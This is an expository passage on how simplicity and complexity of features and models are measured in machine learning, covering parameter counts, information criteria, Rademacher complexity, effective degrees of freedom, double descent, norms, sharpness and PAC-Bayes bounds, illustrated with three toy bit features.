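# Measures of simplicity for features and models in machine learning

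## What can be simple, and why it is measured

In machine learning, "simple" can describe a pattern in data, a trained model, a family of models or an explanation of how a model works. Measures of simplicity are numbers meant to make that description precise. Some count a model's adjustable parameters, some give the length of a description of the model, and others record how much the output changes when part of the input changes. These measures do not form a single scale. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) collects seven definitions of a "simple" feature from earlier papers and finds no consensus among them. The disagreement arises partly because people apply the word to different objects and partly because they want the measures for different purposes.

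### Losses, weights and bits

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, adds an adjustable offset to each result, and applies a simple non-linear step, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The lists that the intermediate layers produce are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

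Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are on examples with known answers. The training loss is the average over the examples in the training set. The test loss is the same average over examples that the network never saw in training, and it estimates the loss on new data. The generalisation gap is the loss on new data minus the training loss, so a network with a training loss of 0.05 and a test loss of 0.30 has an estimated gap of 0.25. A network can have a small gap and still predict badly. For example, a network that guesses blindly has a gap of about zero because it does as badly on old examples as on new ones.

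For a network that sorts inputs into categories, the usual loss is also a codelength, the total number of bits used to encode the correct labels. Suppose one message in eight is spam, and someone wants to send a colleague the correct labels for 800 messages in as few bits as possible. An efficient code gives short codewords to common events and long ones to rare events, so that an event of probability p takes −log2 p bits. "Spam" then takes log2 8 = 3 bits and "not spam" takes log2 (8/7), or about 0.19 bits. (Fractions of a bit make sense because a code can pack many labels together.) For 100 spam messages and 700 others, the codelength is about 435 bits, whereas a plain code at one bit per label would need 800. The average per label, 0.54 bits, is the entropy of the label, which is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the message.

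A good spam filter reduces the number of bits needed to send a colleague the correct labels for a set of emails, because it gives those labels high probabilities. A label with probability p takes about −log2 p bits, and the average over the correct labels is the cross-entropy loss that engineers minimise in training, apart from the base of the logarithm. But the colleague also needs the filter to decode the labels, and sending it takes bits too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses this trade-off to explain learning. A complicated pattern saves more bits than its description takes only when there is enough data.

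### Four objects

"Feature" has two common uses. Paren treats a feature as any function that takes an input and returns one number for the presence or absence of some attribute. "The digit is a 1" is then a feature of an image, even if no network computes it. In interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, a feature is something that a network represents, but the term is used loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things called features: single neurons, directions in the space of activations, elements of a learned dictionary of such directions, and components of a circuit (the part of a network that suffices to perform a task).

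A layer with 500 activations turns each input into a point in a 500-dimensional space. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of a direction and adding the products gives the strength of that direction at the point. With only two activations, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and activations of (3, 4), the strength is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Activations of (4, −3) give 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, although they are just as large. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction, along which inputs about cats tend to score high. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that changing the feature's strength changes the network's behaviour in the matching way. They regard the idea that networks store concepts as directions as a useful approximation. Researchers have steered networks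 by adding single directions to their activations, but they have also found representations that no single direction captures, so a measure of simplicity that assumes directions may not suit every representation.

The next two objects, which people confuse most often, are the class of functions that a model could produce and the one function it does produce. If every weight and offset in a network with a hundred million weights is set to zero, each layer outputs zeros. The network then computes a constant, and it is hard to think of a simpler function. But it still has all its weights, and other settings of them would compute enormously complicated functions. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, use this case to separate model complexity, which belongs to the whole class, from function complexity, which belongs to the one function.

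Their second case is less contrived. They fit two curves to data using a method with two settings, one for how sharply the curves can bend and one for how heavily large coefficients are penalised. One curve comes from the more flexible class but is fitted under the heavier penalty. That curve is the more complex of the two by a measure of the class, but the simpler by a measure of the fitted function. Both rankings are correct because they compare different things.

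Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, make the same distinction with the formula ax² + bx + c. The class contains all quadratics, but with a = 0 and b = c = 1 the function is the straight line x + 1. They write the relation down as

complexity of the class = the largest complexity of any function h in the class (strictly, the supremum),

so that the class sets a ceiling on its members. This is natural for neural networks, but it does not fit every notion of a complex class. Consider a class with only two functions in it, both monstrously complicated. By the formula the class is complex. By the standards of statistical learning theory it is very simple, because a choice between two functions leaves almost no freedom to fit data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, press exactly this point: the classical guarantees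 about generalisation depend on how flexible the class is, and they hold unchanged for a small class made up entirely of complicated functions. "Model complexity" is best kept for this second idea, roughly how many different functions the class could produce.

The last object is an explanation, a human account of how a network reaches its output. An explanation and the function it describes can differ in simplicity. "It flags any message that mentions a prize" is a short explanation of a spam filter, but it may be short because it leaves out most of the filter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of simplicity in explanations: parsimony, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. It warns that these may rank the same explanations differently.

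### What people want the number for

The oldest use of simplicity measures is to predict the generalisation gap. This requires a number that can be computed from a trained network and its training data and that rises and falls with the gap. In the classical theorems, the less flexible a class of functions is, the tighter the bound on the gap. Modern networks belong to classes so large that these bounds are uninformative, yet many of the networks generalise well. A popular explanation is that training tends to find the simple functions within the huge class. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that people who give this explanation switch from the simplicity of a class to the simplicity of a single function without saying so. They know of no theorem that robustly ties the simplicity of a single function to a small gap, and they suspect that the explanation is accepted because simplicity has a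 good reputation. If they are right, measures of function complexity have to be justified by experiment.

Choosing between models requires weighing simplicity against fit, because a straight line fitted to a curved relationship may have a tiny gap between training and test error and still be useless. The measure also has to apply to all the candidates, but Hu and colleagues note that measures designed for different kinds of model usually cannot be compared. Engineers may also want to steer training towards simple functions, as well as rank the results. For this, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, want a measure that works across tasks and architectures, can be computed for large trained networks, and is differentiable, so that training can reduce it along with the loss.

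A third group of researchers wants to predict which of several useful features a network will use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. Image classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape, so a classifier may mislabel a hairless cat because its wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's. The gap between training and test performance doesn't help here, because a network that relies on texture can do well on new photographs of the same kind and fail only when the photographs change. The measure has to apply to features rather than whole networks, and it must be defined independently of which features the network ends up using, since otherwise it couldn't be used to predict them.

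Simplicity is also measured because people want to understand models. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict standard under which a model is transparent if a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. Size matters under this standard, but it is unclear which size to measure, since a decision tree may have thousands of branches even though any one prediction follows a short path through them. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently transparent, and that a very large linear model could be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Understanding depends on people, so a formula can only be a proxy for it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, counts brevity among the most common proxies and holds that only evaluation with human subjects can establish that an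 explanation is understandable.

Someone may prefer simpler models for one purpose but not another. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that it is a mistake to expect the simpler of two models with equal training error to have lower error on new data. He still accepted Occam's razor as a preference for models that people can comprehend.

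### Three small features

A toy case makes it possible to compare the measures on the same objects. Let the input x be a string of 8 random bits, x1 to x8, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the rest. There are 256 such strings. Define three features:

- A is x1.
- B is the parity of x2, x3 and x4: it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if x5, x6, x7 and x8 are all 1, and 0 otherwise.

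For the string 10111101, A is 1, B is 0 because two of its three bits are 1, and C is 0 because x7 is 0. For 01111111, A is 0 and both B and C are 1.

Most people will rank A as the simplest of the three, but B and C are harder to order. B reads fewer bits than C, but someone who knows two of those bits still knows nothing about B's value. C reads four bits, but a single 0 among them determines its value, and always answering "0" is right on 15 of the 16 possible inputs. Each later section that introduces a measure computes it for A, B and C.

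Paren offers the untested suspicion that rival definitions of a simple feature mostly agree in practice, except on carefully constructed functions. A, B and C are such functions. If two measures rank them differently, the measures track different things, but this doesn't show how often they would disagree about features of photographs or text.

### Three questions to put to every measure

**Does it change when only the description of the object changes?** Suppose we replace x2, one of the 8 bits, with the parity of x2, x3 and x4, and leave the other seven alone. No information is lost, since the old x2 is the parity of the new bit, x3 and x4. The new strings are also as random as the old ones. But B is now a single bit, like A, while the old x2 has become a parity of three bits. A measure that counts how many bits a feature reads would therefore rate x2 as simpler than B before the change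 and B as simpler than x2 after it. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point about description length, that a hypothesis can be short in one encoding and long in another. A network's weights can be rewritten in a similar way, because many different settings of them compute the same function. Still, dependence on the description is not always a defect. A network that receives pixels has to work from pixels, so someone who wants to know what it will learn has to take that encoding into account.

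**What choices does the measure depend on?** Many measures require someone to choose a distribution of inputs, a code, a family of decoders or a tolerance for error. For example, C is 1 on one string in 16 when the bits are fair. If each bit were 1 with probability 0.9, the same rule for C would give 1 about 66% of the time, so always answering "0" would be wrong about 66% of the time.

**Has anyone tested the measure against what it is meant to predict?** A plausible definition can fail this test. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier in 27 configurations, three times each, and compared several measures with the gap. Large weights are traditionally a sign of complexity, but networks with larger weights tended to have smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text, adapted to a large collection of photographs under one family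 of training recipes. In these models, sharpness (how much the training loss rises when someone slightly disturbs the weights) also correlated with the gap in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues were promoting their own measure, which did best in both comparisons, so the comparisons were not neutral. But a preference for their own method can't easily explain a correlation with the wrong sign, and they cite earlier work that found the same for sharpness.

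## Counting parameters and effective degrees of freedom

The oldest measure of a model's complexity is the number of its adjustable parameters. Each parameter gives the model one more way to fit the training data, including its noise. Models with more parameters therefore tend to perform better on the training data than on new data, and statisticians correct for this by adding a penalty for each parameter.

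### AIC and BIC

The two best-known penalties are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both start from the log-likelihood ℓ, the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the fitted model gives to the observed outcomes. Apart from its sign and the base of the logarithm, ℓ is the codelength of the labels, so a higher log-likelihood means fewer bits. For a model with p parameters and n training examples,

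AIC = −2ℓ + 2p

BIC = −2ℓ + p ln n

and lower values are better. Suppose an engineer adds an eleventh weight to a spam filter with 1,000 training messages, and ℓ rises from −500 to −498. AIC falls from 1,020 to 1,018, which favours the larger filter. BIC rises from about 1,069 to about 1,072, which favours the smaller one. In general an extra parameter has to raise ℓ by more than 1 to lower AIC, and by more than half of ln n to lower BIC. At n = 1,000 that is about 3.45. In terms of codelength, the extra parameter has to save about 1.4 bits on the labels under AIC and about 5 bits under BIC.

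The penalties differ because the criteria estimate different things. AIC estimates how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, up to a constant that is the same for every model. The estimate is reliable for large samples and for models that describe the data reasonably well, a condition stressed by Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*. BIC approximates the probability of the data under the model, averaged over all parameter settings. The approximation assumes that the likelihood has a single peak, shaped like a bell curve in every direction, which narrows as n grows. Neural networks violate this assumption, because there are usually directions in which the weights can move without changing the function at all. (BIC is a special case of a more general formula that allows for such directions, and the section on the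 local learning coefficient gives it.)

A parameter count also depends on how someone writes the model down. As a polynomial in the bits, feature A is x1 and feature C is x5·x6·x7·x8, so each needs one coefficient. The parity B needs seven:

B = x2 + x3 + x4 − 2·x2·x3 − 2·x2·x4 − 2·x3·x4 + 4·x2·x3·x4

If we write the bits as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, B becomes a constant plus a single product, which takes two coefficients. A also takes two, but C now takes sixteen. The change of encoding leaves the three functions the same but reverses the order of B and C by number of coefficients.

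### The ability to fit arbitrary labels

Statistical learning theory replaces the parameter count with a direct measure of flexibility. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x is greater than t" can label a single point either way, but with two points, no value of t gives "yes" to the smaller and "no" to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "yes if sin(ax) is positive" also have only one parameter, but they can produce any labelling of arbitrarily many well-chosen points, so their VC dimension is infinite. Classes with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in flexibility.

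Rademacher complexity measures the same ability on a given set of inputs. Toss a fair coin for each input xi to get a random label σi of +1 or −1, find the function in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average its score over many rounds of tosses:

Rademacher complexity = average over σ of [ largest value of (1/n) Σ σi·h(xi) over all h in the class ]

For a class with only two functions, "always +1" and "always −1", the score on two inputs is 1 when the coins match and 0 when they differ, so the complexity is 0.5. On 100 inputs it is about 0.08, because heads and tails usually come close to balancing over many tosses. A class that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, however many inputs there are. The classical theorems bound the generalisation gap by a small multiple of the complexity, plus a term that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. A bound near 1 is useless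 because the gap is a difference between error rates, which can't exceed 1.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in effect ran this coin-tossing test on real networks. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with random ones. An Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% training accuracy in both cases. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78%, about chance level, with random labels. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 categories, without any adjustment of the training settings for the harder task. Networks could also fit CIFAR10 when random noise replaced the photographs.

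So the Rademacher complexity of these networks is close to 1, and their VC dimension is presumably at least as large as the training set. Both runs also used the same class of functions, number of parameters and training method, but the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other. A number that depends only on the class can't account for that difference. Parameter counts didn't explain differences between architectures either. A plain network with three hidden layers had 1,735,178 parameters, about 5% more than the Inception network, and also fitted the true training labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was only 52.39%.

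Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the random-label results count against the idea that training confines a network to a much smaller class than its architecture allows. If that class were simple, the gap between training and test error would have to be small for random labels too. Test error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error would also have to be high, but it was almost zero. Explicit penalties don't explain the results either. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the Inception network's test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Training on true labels may still end at weights that are special in some way, and this possibility led later researchers to study measures of the trained network, such as the norms of its weights.

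### The effective number of parameters

Some models have no sensible parameter count. A k-nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts the average label of the k training points closest to the input, and it stores the data rather than a list of weights. In 1986 the statistician Bradley Efron proposed a definition that covers any fitting procedure. Suppose each label yi is a true mean μi plus independent noise with variance σ², and the procedure turns the labels into predictions ŷi. Then

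effective number of parameters = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(yi, ŷi)

The covariance is large when a prediction follows the noise in its own label. Statisticians also call this number the effective degrees of freedom.

Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, give the short proof that ties it to the generalisation gap. Imagine a fresh label for the same input. Its noise is independent of the prediction, so the expected squared error is σ² plus the average of (μi − ŷi)². On the training label the prediction has already moved towards the noise, which lowers the expected squared error by 2·Cov(yi, ŷi). Adding up over the examples gives

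expected error on fresh labels − expected training error = 2σ² × (effective number of parameters)

For squared error, the effective number of parameters is proportional to the expected gap between the error on the training examples and the error on new examples with the same inputs.

The effective number of parameters is easy to compute for a linear smoother, a procedure in which every prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels and the weights don't depend on the labels. The prediction for point i is ŷi = Hi1·y1 + … + Hin·yn. The noise in different labels is independent, so only the term Hii·yi varies with yi, and the covariance of ŷi and yi is Hii·σ². The effective number of parameters is therefore H11 + H22 + … + Hnn, the trace of the weight matrix H. For ordinary linear regression with p coefficients, the trace is p. For k nearest neighbours, each training point contributes 1/k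 to its own prediction, so the trace is n/k. With n = 20 and k = 5, the model has 4 effective parameters.

H depends on the inputs and the fitting procedure but not on the labels, so its trace is the same whatever function the model learns. A linear regression on our 8 bits has 9 effective parameters, one per bit and one for the constant term. If we fit it to all 256 strings, it reproduces A exactly, predicts 0.5 everywhere for B, and captures about 27% of the variance of C, with 9 effective parameters each time. Efron's number therefore can't rank A, B and C when the model is a linear smoother.

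Outside linear smoothers, the effective degrees of freedom can far exceed the number of parameters a procedure appears to use. Janson and colleagues consider two labels that both have a true mean of 10,000 and noise with variance 1. The procedure may keep only one label and must predict zero for the other, so it keeps the larger. Intuitively this uses between one and two parameters, but their simulation gives about 5,630 degrees of freedom. The noise decides which label is larger, so each prediction jumps between 0 and about 10,000. The result still correctly measures how far the training error understates the error on fresh labels, but it should not be read as the size of the model.

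The same example shows why effective degrees of freedom are hard to estimate. The usual shortcut adds up how much each prediction changes when its own label changes slightly. Here, a small change to the label that the procedure keeps changes its prediction by the same amount, and a small change to the other label has no effect, so the shortcut gives 1 instead of 5,630. It misses the rest because small changes almost never trigger the jump. *Degrees of freedom for nonlinear least squares estimation* (2014) proves that the shortcut is biased in general for nonlinear models fitted by least squares, including neural networks trained on squared error.

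### Effective parameters of small neural networks

Zhou and Landsittel avoid the shortcut by changing labels and retraining. They use generalised degrees of freedom, a definition by Jianming Ye that matches Efron's when the noise follows a bell curve, and adapt it to yes/no labels. In the main simulations they flipped 200 labels, 20 at a time, retraining the network and recording its predictions after each change, until they had flipped every label once. After 100 such rounds they fitted a line for each example, relating the network's prediction to the label it had been trained on, and added up the slopes to estimate the degrees of freedom.

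The networks had a single hidden layer, and the labels were pure noise, unrelated to the inputs. These are the estimates for ten hidden units:

| Inputs | Actual parameters | Effective parameters, weight decay 0.01 | Effective parameters, weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 continuous | 41 | 39.1 | 6.6 |
| 8 binary | 101 | 124.2 | 59.3 |
| 8 continuous | 101 | 178.4 | 116.4 |

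Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so the network can make at most four different predictions, and most of its 41 parameters are redundant. With two continuous inputs, the same architecture has ten times as many effective parameters under light weight decay, but only 6.6 under heavy decay. The effective number in the bottom row, 178.4, is larger than the actual number of parameters, which is possible for a nonlinear model. With 200 examples, a value this high means that most predictions closely follow their own labels, so the network has nearly memorised the noise.

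Zhou and Landsittel compared this with an estimate based on AIC, the log-likelihood on the training data minus the log-likelihood under cross-validation, where each prediction comes from a network that did not train on that example. For the network with 178.4 effective parameters, the AIC-based estimate was 404, twice the number of examples. On records of 189 births, the two methods roughly agreed for small models that predicted low birth weight well (9.3 and 8.8 in one case) but disagreed badly for a network that used all eight predictors (124.6 and 270.2). They conclude that generalised degrees of freedom are the more robust measure. Estimates from this method do vary less from run to run, which shows that they are precise, but there was no independent standard of complexity to check their accuracy. A single estimate in the main simulations also takes 1,000 training runs, which is practical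 for a network with ten hidden units but not for a large language model.

### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gets more parameters, falling while the model learns real patterns and then rising as it fits noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues popularised a different account, called double descent, in which test error peaks roughly where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training label, then falls again as more are added. In linear regression the peak comes when the number of coefficients, p, equals the number of training examples, n. At that point usually only one setting of the coefficients fits every noisy label, and those coefficients tend to be huge. With more parameters than examples, infinitely many settings fit exactly, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest coefficients.

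In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reply that the horizontal axis of these plots adds up different kinds of parameter. They re-examined three examples from Belkin's paper that don't involve neural networks. In the decision tree example, the model first grows by adding leaves to one tree. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples, so beyond that limit the model grows by adding trees and averaging their predictions. When Curth and colleagues varied only the number of leaves, the test error followed a U or levelled off, and when they varied only the number of trees, it fell and then levelled off. The second descent starts where the plot switches from adding leaves to adding trees. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

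Linear regression makes a similar switch between two kinds of parameter, though it is less obvious. Curth and colleagues prove that beyond p = n, the solution with the smallest coefficients is the same as an ordinary regression on n combinations of the inputs, chosen without using the labels. Adding parameters improves these combinations, but the regression still fits only n coefficients. They could again move the peak by fixing the number of fitted coefficients at other values, and could produce several peaks by alternating between the two kinds of parameter.

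Curth and colleagues also propose a better measure to plot test error against. If a smoother gives the training labels weights s1, …, sn when it predicts at some input, its effective number of parameters on a set of inputs is n times the average of s1² + … + sn² over those inputs. For k nearest neighbours this is again n/k. Unlike Efron's formula, it also works for inputs outside the training set. A linear smoother that fits every training label exactly always has n effective parameters on the training inputs, but on new inputs it may average over many labels and have far fewer. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number, measured on test inputs, all three double descent curves became U-shaped.

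Allerbo and Schön object that the new axis is too closely tied to the test error it is supposed to explain. If the labels are pure noise with variance σ², the expected test error of a linear smoother is exactly σ² × (1 + effective parameters / n), so error and complexity must rise and fall together, which they say rules out double descent by construction. This claim is somewhat too strong, because with real labels the test error also includes systematic mistakes, which the formula leaves out. The objection also doesn't apply to the experiments with shifted peaks, which don't use the new axis. Curth and colleagues left open whether a similar switch occurs in neural networks.

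### Feature-similarity complexity

Allerbo and Schön propose an axis that doesn't refer to error. Many models first turn an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), the feature vector, and then predict with a weighted sum of that list. If two inputs have feature vectors that point in the same direction, the model can't predict one without fixing the other up to scale. If the vectors are at right angles, it can choose the two predictions independently. The feature-similarity complexity is

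1 − average of cos²(angle between φ(x) and φ(x′))

over pairs of inputs x and x′. It is 0 when all the feature vectors are parallel and close to 1 when nearly all pairs are at right angles.

A neural network has no fixed feature vector, so Allerbo and Schön use its parameter gradient, the list of rates at which the output for a given input changes as each weight changes. If two inputs have parallel gradients, any small change to the weights that changes one output also changes the other. These gradients change during training, so the complexity of the whole run is an average over the training steps, in which steps that reduce the loss more count for more.

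For k nearest neighbours, the squared cosine is replaced by a similarity of 1 if one training point is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, and 0 if it is not. Each point counts as its own neighbour, so k − 1 of the other n − 1 points have similarity 1. The complexity is

1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1)

With n = 20 and k = 5, the complexity is 1 − 4/19, or about 0.79. If k = n, the model predicts the overall average for every input and the complexity is 0, but Efron's formula still gives one effective parameter.

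The measure also applies to decision trees, where two inputs in the same leaf have a similarity of 1, so it can at least rank the smallest trees that compute our three features. The tree for A has two leaves, each holding half the strings. Two random strings share a leaf half the time, so the complexity is 0.5. The tree for B needs eight equal leaves and has a complexity of 0.875. The tree for C can stop at the first 0, so it needs only five leaves, and the largest holds half the strings. Its complexity is about 0.66. C is simpler than B by this measure, although it reads more bits.

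Allerbo and Schön prove that the measure changes as expected in several familiar settings. It rises with the degree of a polynomial model and with every new split in a decision tree, and it falls as k grows in k-nearest neighbors or as a smoothing model averages over longer distances. It also rises as a random forest gets more trees, as long as the trees differ. The measure of Curth and colleagues instead falls as the forest grows. More trees allow a finer division of the inputs, but averaging over them makes the prediction depend less on any single label.

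The disagreement extends to double descent. Allerbo and Schön repeated Belkin's experiments and plotted test error against their own measure. They still found a second descent for random forests and for regression on random features. For neural networks and boosted trees it disappeared, because the largest models had lower complexity than some smaller ones. One of the network experiments contained a hidden switch like those Curth and colleagues had found elsewhere. On images of handwritten digits, Belkin's team had started each small network from the trained weights of the previous one but the large networks from random weights, and the second descent began exactly at the changeover. On photographs of cats and dogs, Allerbo and Schön used random starting weights throughout. The second descent then appeared when they plotted error against the number of hidden units, but not against their measure.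 These networks had one hidden layer and 1,000 training images, and the complexity was calculated from a random 20 of those images, so the result may not apply to large networks.

For models with fixed features, the measure depends only on the features and the inputs, so it is the same whichever function the model has learned. A heavier penalty on large weights doesn't change it, and a hard limit on their size doesn't either, unless the model is rewritten so that the limit becomes part of the features.

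For neural networks, the measure doesn't fully separate the model from the function it currently computes, because the gradients depend on the current weights. In the previous section's example, all of the network's weights and offsets are zero. If its hidden units replace negative values with zero, only the final offset can change the output to first order, and it changes the output equally for every input. The gradients are therefore all parallel, and the complexity at those weights is 0 regardless of the network's size. For a network, the measure describes the functions that a small change in the weights can produce, which may be far simpler than the class as a whole.

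## Norms, margins, sharpness and PAC-Bayes as proxies for the generalisation gap

A proxy for the generalisation gap is a number computed from one trained network and its training data, unlike measures that describe a whole class of models.

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) explains how a property of one network can still support a theorem about a class of networks. Suppose the proxy has the value 7 for a trained network. We can then consider only the networks with a value of 7 or less. If that smaller class is inflexible, the gap must be small, even though the full architecture could fit random labels. Neyshabur and colleagues also want a proxy to match what happens in practice. It should be lower after training on true labels than on random ones, and it should fall when extra hidden units reduce the test error.

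### Norms and margins

In a linear model, small weights limit flexibility however many weights there are, because the output can't change much between similar inputs. The simplest proxy carries this idea over to networks:

parameter norm = √(w1² + w2² + … + wd²)

A network multiplies weights from successive layers together, so other norms use products. A path runs from one input to the output through one unit in each layer, and

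path norm = √( sum over all paths of (product of the weights on the path)² )

The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can multiply the length of a vector, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm product multiplies these norms across all layers and gives an upper bound on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that this bound isn't enough by itself, because the generalisation guarantee it gives weakens exponentially with the number of values in each input.

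The distance from initialisation is the parameter norm of w − w0, where w0 is the list of random starting weights. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), a comparison of many proxies, credits this measure to Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter. The starting weights may be large, but they contain no information about the training labels, so only the difference w − w0 can contain that information.

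We can compute the path norm for small networks that produce our three features. Let relu(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let s = x2 + x3 + x4. Then

A = relu(x1)

B = relu(s) − 2·relu(s − 1) + 2·relu(s − 2)

C = relu(x5 + x6 + x7 + x8 − 3)

The network for A has one path with a product of 1, so its path norm is 1. C has four such paths and a path norm of 2. B has nine paths, three each with products of 1, −2 and 2, so its path norm is √27, or about 5.2. The path norm ignores the offsets. By this measure, C is simpler than B for these weights, but other weights that compute the same features can have different path norms.

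Norms of classifiers need one more correction. A classifier gives each label a score and predicts the label with the highest. If someone halves the weights in the last layer, every score halves and the norms fall, but the predictions stay the same. Training causes the opposite problem. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy loss by making all the scores larger, so the norms keep growing. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that the norm then mostly reflects how long training went on. They correct for this with the margin:

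margin = score of the correct label − highest score of any other label

Halving the last layer's weights halves both the path norm and the margin, so their ratio stays the same. The smallest margin in the training set may depend on one unusual image, so Neyshabur and colleagues use the 5th percentile of the margins in their experiments.

### Sharpness

The idea that flat minima, where sharpness is low, generalise better goes back to a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. If the loss barely changes when we round the weights, a few digits per weight are enough to describe the network, and a network with a short description has less room to store the noise in its training labels.

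The usual measures start from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its trace adds up the curvature along each weight. Its top eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. At a minimum, a short step of length r in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about c·r²/2. Both numbers describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the weights, so a third measure uses steps of a definite size ρ:

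sharpness = largest value of L(w + ε) − L(w) over all changes ε of length at most ρ

where L is the training loss. Some researchers average over random changes instead of searching for the worst one.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory connects norms and sharpness in a single bound. Before seeing the training data, we choose a prior P, a probability distribution over the weights. A common choice is a bell curve around zero for each weight. After training, we choose a posterior Q, usually a narrow bell curve around each trained weight. The bound applies to a randomised network that draws its weights from Q, which need not be the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

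For m training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, give this form:

average loss on new data ≤ average training loss + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) )

Both averages are over weights drawn from Q. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights drawn from Q.

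The divergence is a kind of complexity because it measures how precisely the training data had to determine the weights. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 1,000 settings of the weights. If the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to about 10 bits, the number needed to pick out one setting from 1,000. If 500 of the settings fit the data equally well and the posterior spreads evenly over them, the divergence is only ln 2, or 1 bit. A flat minimum helps keep the divergence small because a wide posterior around it still has a low training loss.

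The bound holds for every posterior Q at once, so we can choose Q after training. The prior P can't depend on the training labels. If it could, we could set P equal to Q, and the divergence would be zero even for a network that had memorised random labels.

The choice of prior also decides how useful the bound is. If P and Q are bell curves of the same width σ in every direction,

KL(Q‖P) = (squared distance between their centres) / (2σ²)

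With the prior centred at zero, the divergence is the squared parameter norm divided by 2σ². Centring the prior at the starting weights replaces the norm with the distance from initialisation. This prior is legitimate because the starting weights can be chosen before seeing the data. For example, a network trained on 50,000 examples might have a squared parameter norm of 100 but a squared distance from initialisation of only 4. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the prior at zero gives a divergence of 5,000 and bounds the gap by 0.22. The prior at the starting weights gives a divergence of 200 and a much tighter bound of 0.046. Both bounds hold.

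Sharpness affects the bound through the average training loss. For a smooth loss and a small σ, random changes to the weights raise the loss by about σ²/2 times the Hessian trace. A larger σ increases this rise but reduces the divergence. Doubling σ in the example cuts the divergence from 5,000 to 1,250. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore argue that sharpness can't bound the gap unless we combine it with a measure such as a norm. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same framework to derive a bound from the spectral norm and the parameter norm of each layer.

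### One function, many weights

Consider a network with a single hidden unit and two weights:

f(x) = w2·relu(w1·x)

A network with one ReLU hidden unit and weights (1, 1) outputs x for positive inputs and 0 for the rest. Changing the weights to (10, 0.1) makes the hidden activation ten times as large, but the second weight divides it by ten, so every output stays the same. This function-preserving rescaling can't affect the generalisation gap, but it raises the squared parameter norm from 2 to 100.01.

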